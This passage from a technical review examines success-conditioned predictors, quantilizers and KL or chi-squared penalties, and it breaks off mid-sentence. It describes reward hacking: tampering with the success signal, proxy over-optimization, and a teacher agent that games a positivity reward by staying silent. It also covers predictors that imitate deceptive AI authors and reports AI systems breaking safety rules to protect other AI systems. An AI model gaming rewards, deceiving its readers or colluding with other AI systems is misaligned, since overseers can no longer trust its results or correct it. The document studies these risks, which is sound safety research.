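*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a related idea for quantilizers that choose a whole policy for a task with many steps, rather than a single action. An unknown penalty in the reward replaces the unknown cost. A designer can always find a solution whose actions depend only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to record its past luck. A running limit does need such a record, as well as accurate prior probabilities for rare actions. If the model overstates the prior probability of a dangerous action, the program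 will underestimate how far the agent has moved from the prior.

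## What happens when the success signal is wrong

The case that success-conditioned predictors are safer is strongest when the success measurement is wrong, because their prior makes them less likely to take an action that a maximizer would always choose. To see how much this helps in the three-option example, suppose that tampering has a measured return of 100 but a true value of −100, and that the measured returns of the steady option and the gamble are accurate.

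| System | Tampering | Average measured return | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Predictor, return of at least 10 | 1.2% | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Predictor, proportional label | 6.1% | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Predictor, return of at least 40 | 34.5% | 31.2 | −37.8 |
| Predictor, return of at least 41 | 100% | 100 | −100 |
| Maximizer of measured return | 100% | 100 | −100 |

Only the predictor with a target of 10 improves on the prior's true value. A target of 41 gives no protection against the wrong signal, because no episode with an accurate signal can reach it, so the predictor behaves exactly like the maximizer.

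The proportional label, the simplest remedy for luck, does worse than the prior here because it gives more weight to higher readings, whether or not they are true. If tampering produced a reading of 1,000 instead of 100, the probability of tampering under this label would rise to 37%, and with a reading of a million it would exceed 99%. Under a target of 10, it would stay at 1.2% in both cases. A designer who worries about both luck and false readings therefore has to compromise, since a low target ignores the size of a false reading but also real differences in return above the target.

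### True value plus error

Most faulty measurements are less extreme than tampering. A common model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is the error. Selecting for a high U then selects partly for good results and partly for large errors.

If V and X are independent and have normal distributions with an average of zero, the average true value at a proxy score of u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

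as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When the error varies as much as the true value does, half of every extra point is real. The proxy overstates the improvement, but a higher threshold still brings better results.

What happens depends on how rare large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proves two results about conditioning on the measured score U being above a threshold when the error is independent of the true value. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any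 exponential as x grows, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value falls back to the prior's average as the threshold rises.

The most likely explanation of an extreme score depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 5, so a score of 10 probably combines a good true result with a moderately large error. If they are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so error alone can explain an extreme score.

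Suppose the true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, conditioning on a score of at least 10 gives an average true value of 5.1, and conditioning on a score of at least 100 gives about 50. If the probability of an error above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, the averages are about 0.3 and 0.03.

Independent error is a fairly mild failure, because even in the heavy-tailed case the selected results are on average as good as the prior's. It also affects the two designs in much the same way. A maximizer that searches many options would probably pick one with an extreme error and an ordinary true value, so it would gain nothing either.

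### When high scores and bad results go together

Tampering makes the error large and the true value low through the same action, so the two are no longer independent and thin tails don't offer protection.

Kwa and colleagues give a mild example of dependence. The true value again has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but only ordinary results, those with true values between −1 and 1, have measurement error, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An extreme score almost always comes from an ordinary result with a large error, so the average true value of results that pass the threshold levels off as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because results near the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors to pass.

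With tampering, the average true value falls instead of levelling off. Suppose that episodes without tampering have accurately measured returns, again normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One episode in 10,000 involves tampering, passes any threshold and has a true value of −100.

| Return threshold | Tampering after conditioning | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 0.01% | −0.01 |
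| 1 | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6.9% | −3.8 |
| 4 | 76% | −75 |

A maximizer would tamper every time. The predictor is useful at a threshold of 2 and disastrous at 4. The operator can't find the best setting without knowing how common tampering is and how much harm it does.

Making tampering much rarer in the prior raises the threshold at which it becomes dangerous surprisingly little. Tampering makes up half of the successes at a threshold of about 3.7 if it occurs in one episode in 10,000, and at about 6.0 if it occurs in one in a billion. Honest success becomes rare so quickly at high thresholds that even a tiny probability of tampering soon overtakes it. In a task where exceptional honest results are more common, the operator could safely set a higher threshold.

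### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers seldom train language models as pure maximizers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the original model.

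This looks like maximization with a safety margin, but it has the same optimum as a form of conditioning, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Let P be the original model, π the new one and R(x) the score of an answer x. Training aims to maximize

E[R] − (1/β) × KL(π, P)

where the average is over answers from π. Now let P* be the original model conditioned with exponential weights:

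P*(x) = P(x) × exp(βR(x)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of P* gives

(1/β) × (ln Z − KL(π, P*))

Since ln Z does not depend on the new model, the objective increases only when the divergence from P* decreases. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals P*, so P* is the unique optimum.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for whole episodes of an agent's behaviour. The match is exact in that case only if the agent controls everything that happens, because exponential conditioning otherwise becomes risk-seeking.

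When the KL-penalized learner in the three-option example uses average measured returns as scores, it tampers 2.5% of the time at β = 0.01, 50% at β = 0.05 and 99% at β = 0.1. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same range in terms of evidence, where a learner with a strong penalty updates modestly on the reward and one with a weak penalty treats the reward as close to certain truth. A success-conditioned predictor and a KL-penalized learner therefore differ in degree, depending on how steeply each increases the weight of high scores.

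*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains in an appendix how a return-conditioned predictor can reproduce the KL-penalized optimum. The operator picks a target return at random, with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its exponential weight, and then conditions the predictor on that return. Marks expected this system to exploit a faulty reward model much as KL-penalized learning does.

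Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. A false reward makes the target itself wrong, so better training only brings the model closer to the wrong distribution. Stopping training early can therefore give a better result than finishing it, as experiments have found.

### Over-optimization in language models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a system optimizes a proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. Then they optimized a language model against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer the proxy scores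 highest out of as many as 60,000.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. By this formula, the whole gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. A proxy that peaks at 100 draws would reach that point at about five million draws, so the compute needed for sampling limits how far best-of-n can over-optimize.

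Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It also moved much further from the original model for the same gain, although the two methods looked similar when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this might depend on the training settings.

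Independent normal error cannot explain the decline, because with such error more selection always helps. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked whether reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger of the two. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. A search for sequences with extreme scores also found little to exploit, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline instead to dependence between error and quality, where the features that inflate a reward model's score also make the answer worse, which is more dangerous than independent error.

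Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that when a language model is trained directly on people's preferences, its win rate rises and then falls, and that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits this pattern.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory predicts that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

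√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the operator allows. If quality has a normal distribution, the best of many answers improves only slowly as their number grows, and a limited set of comparisons can identify the best among only so many.

The peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for the square root of M, although ln M did almost as well. If the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons takes a trillion comparisons. Allowing a KL divergence much larger than ln M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

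Aouad and colleagues found almost the same curve for exponential weights as for best-of-n, which fits the view that these methods differ mainly in degree. They calculated the exponential case by reweighting sampled answers, without training a new model. Their theory covers only the errors that come from having too few comparisons. It doesn't include answers that score very high but have terrible results, so we can't learn much from it about tampering.

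Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or reverses once. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the *hacking threshold*, and they provide an algorithm that finds it from examples with known true quality. Their conclusion seems to depend on true quality also reversing at most once as the proxy score rises. A proxy that is misleading at two separate score levels could produce two peaks, and an operator who stopped at the first decline might miss a higher second peak.

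They also showed that best-of-n is close to exponential conditioning. Assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, if the operator draws the number of answers at random from a suitable Poisson distribution, the system needs at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the exponential optimum to reach the same average proxy score.

### Limiting error with a chi-squared penalty

Best-of-n limits the damage a faulty reward model can do, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. If the reward model's average squared error over answers from the prior is ε², then its average squared error over the answers best-of-n returns is at most nε², and its average error is at most ε√n. For exact success conditioning, the corresponding limit on average error is ε/√P(S). Using four times as many draws, or a success event one quarter as likely, doubles the limit.

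*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n does lose quality at about this rate on some problems. The trouble is that n determines both how many candidates the system sees and how far it can move toward rare answers with large errors. The paper's alternative weights each answer by its prior probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a floor, and gives no weight to answers at or below the floor. Extra draws then make the sampling more accurate without making the selection more extreme.

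This rule exactly maximizes the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. It is also equivalent to conditioning on a success label that grows linearly with the score above a raised floor. A KL penalty likewise corresponds to conditioning on a label that grows exponentially with the score.

The difference matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15, by moving 1% of its probability to answers that score above 1,000. Moving 0.001% to answers that score above a million would bring the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that such gains are possible for any heavy-tailed score, so a policy can have an enormous proxy score, almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. The chi-squared divergences of the two example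 policies are about 100,000 and 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out both.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
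| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The chi-squared method prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Several of the differences are within statistical noise. Improving the reward model helped much more than changing the selection rule, but an operator who can't tell how good the reward model is still has reason to prefer the chi-squared method.

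Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extended the argument to agents that act over many steps. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the prior's behaviour. Measuring each gain in standard deviations under the prior, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the formula no longer guarantees a positive true gain.

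Even rare tampering can violate the assumption. In the three-option example, with a 1% prior for tampering, the correlation between the options' average measured and true values is −0.48. Lowering that prior to 0.1% and giving the difference to the steady option raises the correlation to +0.55. The theorem is useful only when tampering is very rare under the prior or does limited harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested different penalties in simulations where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour. In the traffic simulation, for example, where the proxy was average speed, the maximizer learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Some penalties compared only the agent's actions with those of the base policy, which plays the role of the prior. Others compared how often the agent and the base policy reached each situation and what they did there. The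 table gives the true reward (higher is better) at the best penalty strength tested.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
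| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose simulation, whether the penalty compared actions or the resulting states mattered far more than which divergence it used. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Small changes accumulate in much the same way when an agent re-conditions after every step. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. In that setting, the true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with KL and 9.16 without a penalty.

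These results probably overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. An operator with only the proxy cannot do that.

### Training on text labelled by quality

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used quality labels to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. The system generated answers, scored them with a commercial toxicity detector and sorted them by score into five equal groups. It then trained the model to produce each group's answers when given that group's marker, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. In the next round, it generated new answers using the best group's marker.

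Each model had 25 attempts at every prompt. The probability that at least one attempt was toxic fell from 52% for GPT-2 to 4.4% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 3.5% with Quark. Quark's text also stayed closer to ordinary English than PPO's by an automatic measure.

However, the detector was a proxy, and human judges saw less difference between the methods. On prompts like those in training, they rated Quark less toxic than PPO in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. On prompts from a different source, the figures were 15% and 8%. The human ratings support Quark's improvement over GPT-2 more clearly than its small advantage over PPO.

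Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) and Cui and colleagues (2026) instead used labels from the start of training. In both cases, a large share of the training text already has the label that marks success, so conditioning on that label can shift the model's output only to a limited extent.

A coarse label of this kind limits the harm a faulty classifier can cause. Suppose that 90% of the training text is labeled "good", and that one passage in 10,000 is harmful but mislabeled "good". Conditioning on the "good" label raises the probability of such a passage from 0.010% to 0.011%. If the operator instead conditions on the top 0.1% of scores, and the harmful passages all score that high, they make up 10% of the output. If a harmful passage had the highest score, a maximizer of the classifier's score would produce only that passage.

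## When the prior itself contains the danger

A success-conditioned predictor can be dangerous even when the success signal is accurate. The 1/P(S) ceiling helps only if bad behaviour is rare under the model's prior compared with success by acceptable means. A model trained on text has learned from many kinds of authors and gives some probability to those whose advice nobody should follow. Asking for an exceptional result can make those authors the most likely.

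### Inferring who produced a result

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to illustrate the problem. If a model learns that someone played an exceptionally strong game in 1990, the best explanation is a human champion. If the game took place in 2022, the best explanation is a chess program, because by then programs played far better than people.

The same inference applies to any impressive result. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to a human author and 0.01 to an AI author. The human has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the result that the operator asks for, and the AI has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The two explanations then have these weights:

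human: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099

AI: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the AI. Here 1/P(S) is about 9,900, so the ceiling offers no protection against something that starts at 1%. With a less ambitious request, the human remains the likelier author:

| Result requested | Human author's chance | AI author's chance | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1% |
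| Very good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Outstanding | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 83% |
| Almost unheard of | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 99% |

A success-conditioned predictor that assigns high probability to a certain author will also predict whatever else that author would write, including things outside the success condition. An AI author may be harmless, but if it is manipulative, the predicted text may be too. An expected-return maximizer instead picks the text with the highest expected score, whoever might have written it, so it produces manipulative text only if that text scores best.

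Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild case in a version of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. They had it complete a sentence naming the author both before and after it wrote a bland article about the future of AI. It answered "Sophia" before and "an AI writer" after. The model seems to have treated its own text as evidence about the author, although its extra training to follow instructions may also have influenced the answer.

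### A solution written by a deceptive system

The most serious version of the argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Suppose an operator asks a powerful predictor for a document from one year in the future that contains a full solution. People are very unlikely to produce one that soon, so the prediction also depends on how likely other explanations for the document are. One is that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate its readers. An AI could do this fairly easily, because the operator can condition only on what the document looks like, not on whether the solution works.

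The predictor's answer can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher would be unwise, even though their abilities are only human. The danger can also arise without any text by such a system in the training data, since a good model gives some probability to things absent from that data.

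If deceptive systems are unlikely to exist in the period the model predicts, conditioning is fairly safe, but the world was already fairly safe without it. If they are likely to exist, the model will probably predict their work. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning reduces overall risk only if operators can find conditions that make the model unlikely to predict such work even when deceptive systems are likely to exist.

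The hardest case is a deceptive system that already exists without anyone knowing. If it can fake any observation the operator asks for, no observation counts as evidence against it. Suppose the model gives this possibility a probability of one in 10,000. If the requested observation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring without being faked, the hidden system accounts for 9% of the cases in which it appears. If that chance is one in a million, the hidden system accounts for 99%. These figures assume the system would always fake the observation. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the chance of a genuine observation could be a hundred times lower for the same risk.

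Repeated sampling can lead to the same danger. Jermyn warns in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that if an operator asks for many plans by a good and very capable biologist and keeps the best one, that plan may come from a deceptive AI posing as the biologist.

More evidence of skill does not rule this out. In *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn imagines a prompt in which Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, does well on a set of test tasks. She could be a genuine expert, an overconfident person who got lucky, or a deceptive AI pretending to cooperate. Adding that Alice has proved 132 theorems makes the overconfident person less likely, but it hardly changes the odds between the expert and the deceptive AI, since both could prove them. Jermyn suggests describing a world in which a deceptive AI would gain by revealing itself, and then checking whether Alice does. This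 could expose an AI that betrays people openly, but not one that steers them slowly or waits for a distant date.

Commenters on that post disagreed about how likely a model would consider a hidden AI. One argued that the stranger the world an operator describes, the more likely it is that a deceptive AI arranged it. Someone replied by asking why a model trained on an enormous amount of real text would favor that explanation over people having done something strange. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) judged the risk of a manipulative prediction very low at the time. It recommended accepting some of that risk to reduce the chance of likelier failures, such as running out of time to solve alignment. That judgement may have been right for 2022 models, but as AI systems improve, an AI author becomes a better explanation for any impressive result.

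### Keeping human authors likely

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make the model predict people instead of AI systems. An operator could ask about a world with less advanced AI, for example one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories and researchers have worked undisturbed for many years. But each added detail makes the condition less likely. Suppose the disaster has a probability of one in 1,000, and the researchers then solve the problem one time in 100. The chance that both happen is one in 100,000, so a hidden AI system with a probability of one in 10,000 would account for 91% of the cases where the problem appears solved.

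Developers could instead train the model only on old text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was much less plausible. This protects against the hidden system more directly, but it discards useful data and limits what the operator can ask about.

An operator could also split a research project into parts and request them separately. Suppose each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising honestly. With the same hidden system as before, each answer has a 9% chance of coming from that system. If the operator includes the first answer in the second request, the model conditions on two unlikely results together. The chance that both arise honestly is one in a million if they are independent, and the hidden system's share rises to 99%. Leaving earlier answers out of later requests avoids this, but with ten requests, each carrying an independent 9% risk, there is still a 61% chance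 that at least one answer comes from a deceptive system.

Hubinger and colleagues see less promise in the other remedies:

- Machine-checkable proofs are harder to fake, but few useful results take that form, and readers could still come across manipulative text.
- Describing a world in which developers build AI safely requires knowing which methods are safe. It could serve as a backstop if the model predicts an AI author anyway.
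- Asking the model how to condition it is a more modest request than asking for a full solution, but the operator still has to trust the author of the answer.
- Removing AI text from the training data might teach the model never to predict any. A few missed documents could undo this, and a deceptive AI could still influence what people write.

The remaining option is to make less ambitious requests. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measuring how good the answers are, and stopping when they no longer improve. Past that point, a more ambitious request makes an AI author more likely without any benefit. They hope that careful conditioning can safely produce anything that a conceivable group of people could achieve. They expect it to fail for anything beyond that, because the model would almost certainly predict an AI author.

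### What the training data contain now

Much more of the web now comes from AI than when Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their detectors' errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

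This estimate shows how far the starting odds may have moved. If the prior probability of an AI author in the earlier table were 24% instead of 1%, the probability of an AI author for a "very good" result would rise from 9% to 76%. The share of AI text in any particular training set may differ from the estimate, because developers filter their data and may include older pages, and because the estimate counts human-written pages that AI only edited.

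Choosing better-known websites would only partly help. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most central websites, measured by the links between sites, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central. The text is also hard to remove. One of the detectors they tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of languages other than English.

Most of this text is probably harmless, and the share of deceptive authors matters more than the share of AI authors. Human writing can also be dangerous. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models trained to continue human text may imitate human drives. This could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* bases its optimism on records in which people complete a task without causing harm. Such records are easier to collect for a video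 game than for everything people write online.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

A model trained only on the actions of people its developers trust is still only an imitation of those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that maximizes reward under a limit on its KL divergence from an imitator. It shows that staying close to the imitator is a much weaker constraint than staying close to the person being imitated.

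A person might never press a certain button, while an imitator of that person presses it with a probability of one in a million. The imitator is almost perfect by the usual measure of prediction error. An agent that presses the button half the time has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person would never press it.

An ideal Bayesian imitator has to leave room for such actions, because it can't be sure what the person would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues prove that this uncertainty leaves room for an agent that pursues almost the highest possible reward. Let E be a simple event that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy with almost the highest possible value whose KL divergence from the imitator, measured in bits, is at most about

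K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward function, v is the value the policy has to exceed, h is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts the actions of an agent that pursues reward. Since E has never happened, the two fit the existing data equally well. The twin needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it less weight, but the weight never falls to zero. If the extra program is 20 bits long, the twin has about a millionth of the weight of the original hypothesis. Switching to the twin's behaviour then adds about 20 bits of KL divergence, and the agent can continue that behaviour for the rest of its life with almost no further increase.

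More training data barely helps, because as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A success-conditioned predictor has the same weakness. Conditioning on success favours any rare behaviour that reliably succeeds, so the reward-seeking twins dominate the predictor's output when honest success is even rarer. A limit on chi-squared divergence would restrict them more tightly than a limit on KL divergence.

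### The silent teacher

The theorem is about an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it shows only that a harmful policy exists, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher and received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the teacher's total KL divergence from the imitator could not exceed 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

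The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With a limit of 20, the teacher used much of its allowance early to establish the silence, then needed almost none of it to continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10, it stayed silent less reliably.

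Conditioning on a one-in-22,000 event produces a KL divergence of 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who stays silent in this way. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people than from the model of them. Longer conversations did not make the teacher behave more normally, even though the same total KL limit then allowed less divergence per token.

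An automatic judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the agent with a limit of 10 in 85%. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, within a small limit, switch an imitator to a simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not confirm the theory's further claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned a high reward.

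This also qualifies an argument from *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, which offers as reassurance that image and text models usually give ordinary output even for nonsense prompts. Mixtral also seldom produces a silent teacher under ordinary sampling, and the behaviour becomes common only when an optimizer searches for it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator uses 50% and 30% and requests help from a person the remaining 20% of the time. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any agent close to the imitator is at least as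 close to the person. The requests for help become rarer with experience, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

### What the successful people knew

Data from trusted people who always succeeded can still mislead a predictor that lacks information those people had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize is, opens each box half the time. It predicts that the prize is in whichever box it opens, because the chosen box always held the prize in the data, and it is wrong half the time.

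Suppose the right box returns 100, the wrong box returns −100, and a third option always returns 10. In the records, the 20% of people who know where the prize is open that box, and everyone else takes the 10. If the operator asks a success-conditioned predictor for a return of at least 50, it always opens a box. It has no information about which box is right, so its return averages zero.

The ceiling fails here because it assumes the agent's actions have the same consequences as they did in the data. Losses never occur in the records, so the model gives them a prior probability of zero, yet the agent loses half the time. The repairs for luck don't help either, because they rely on records of failed gambles, and every box opened in the data contains the prize.

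An expected-return maximizer that learns from the same records makes the same mistake, because the average recorded return for opening a box is 100. A maximizer that tries the options itself soon learns that opening a box at random returns zero on average and takes the certain 10 instead.

Ortega and colleagues explain that an operator who conditions on a goal gives the model false information. In the data, success is evidence that the person knew the right choice, but an operator's request for success doesn't give the model that knowledge.

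The agent's own actions can mislead it in the same way. In another example there are five slot machine arms, the best of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An agent that imitates the expert without knowing the best arm starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 and treats this choice as though the expert had made it, its belief that arm 3 is best rises to 60% before it sees any result. If the arm then fails to pay, the belief is still 33%, whereas an agent that learns only from the result would lower it to 7.7%.

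Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method. The agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it treated its own actions as evidence. When it learned only from the results, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of every run.

The correct method treats the agent's past actions as *interventions*, meaning actions chosen without knowing what the expert knew. The agent then updates its beliefs on what happens after an action, but not on having chosen it. Developers can train a model this way by letting it act and asking an expert what they would have done at each point. This isn't possible with only old recordings, a case that Ortega and colleagues describe as an open problem. The error of updating on its own choices matters little when the agent can observe nearly everything the expert knew.

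### Scientist AI

Researchers have recently tried to prevent some of these problems through the design of predictors' training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that has no goals of its own and few ways to act on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed a formal argument for its safety.

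Their design separates facts from claims. A statement from the Flat Earth Society would enter the training data as a record that the society made the claim, with the source and date. The predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. An operator with a proposed alignment solution could therefore ask how likely it is to work, instead of asking how a document titled as an alignment solution would continue. The predictor would include a deceptive author among the possible explanations for the proposal.

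Bengio and colleagues also want to train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate its sources. They give requirements for sorting the data into facts and claims, but not a complete algorithm.

A further requirement is that the predictor must not favor forecasts because they make themselves true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prediction that a stock will fall can cause people to sell, which lowers the price. A predictor that favored such forecasts would be steering the world toward predictable outcomes. Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people see its answers. Developers are also barred from choosing between versions based on how accurate their forecasts proved after release.

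Under these conditions, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Possible predictors fall into groups with similar training errors. Before training, the share of dangerous predictors in any group is at most R, and training can multiply that share by at most C. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most R times C, which is one in a million if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000. Like the 1/P(S) ceiling, this bound multiplies a starting probability by a limit on how much it can grow. Bengio and colleagues argue, without measuring either quantity, that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is probably small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

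The result also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce a particular effect. It doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognize every hazard, and it doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. Such an agent would propose actions, and the predictor would block any that raised the estimated odds of harm by more than a set amount. If the agent searched through many plans for one that passed, it would tend to find plans whose harm even an honest predictor had underestimated.

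## How retraining on successes removes the limit

Every limit so far is relative to a fixed prior, but many developers change the prior by retraining. They sample episodes from a model, train it to imitate the successful ones, and then sample again from the new model. The behaviour selected in one round becomes the prior for the next, so each round can multiply the probability of a rare action again.

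Suppose the agent makes a single decision and action a succeeds with probability Q(a). If the training is exact, then after k rounds

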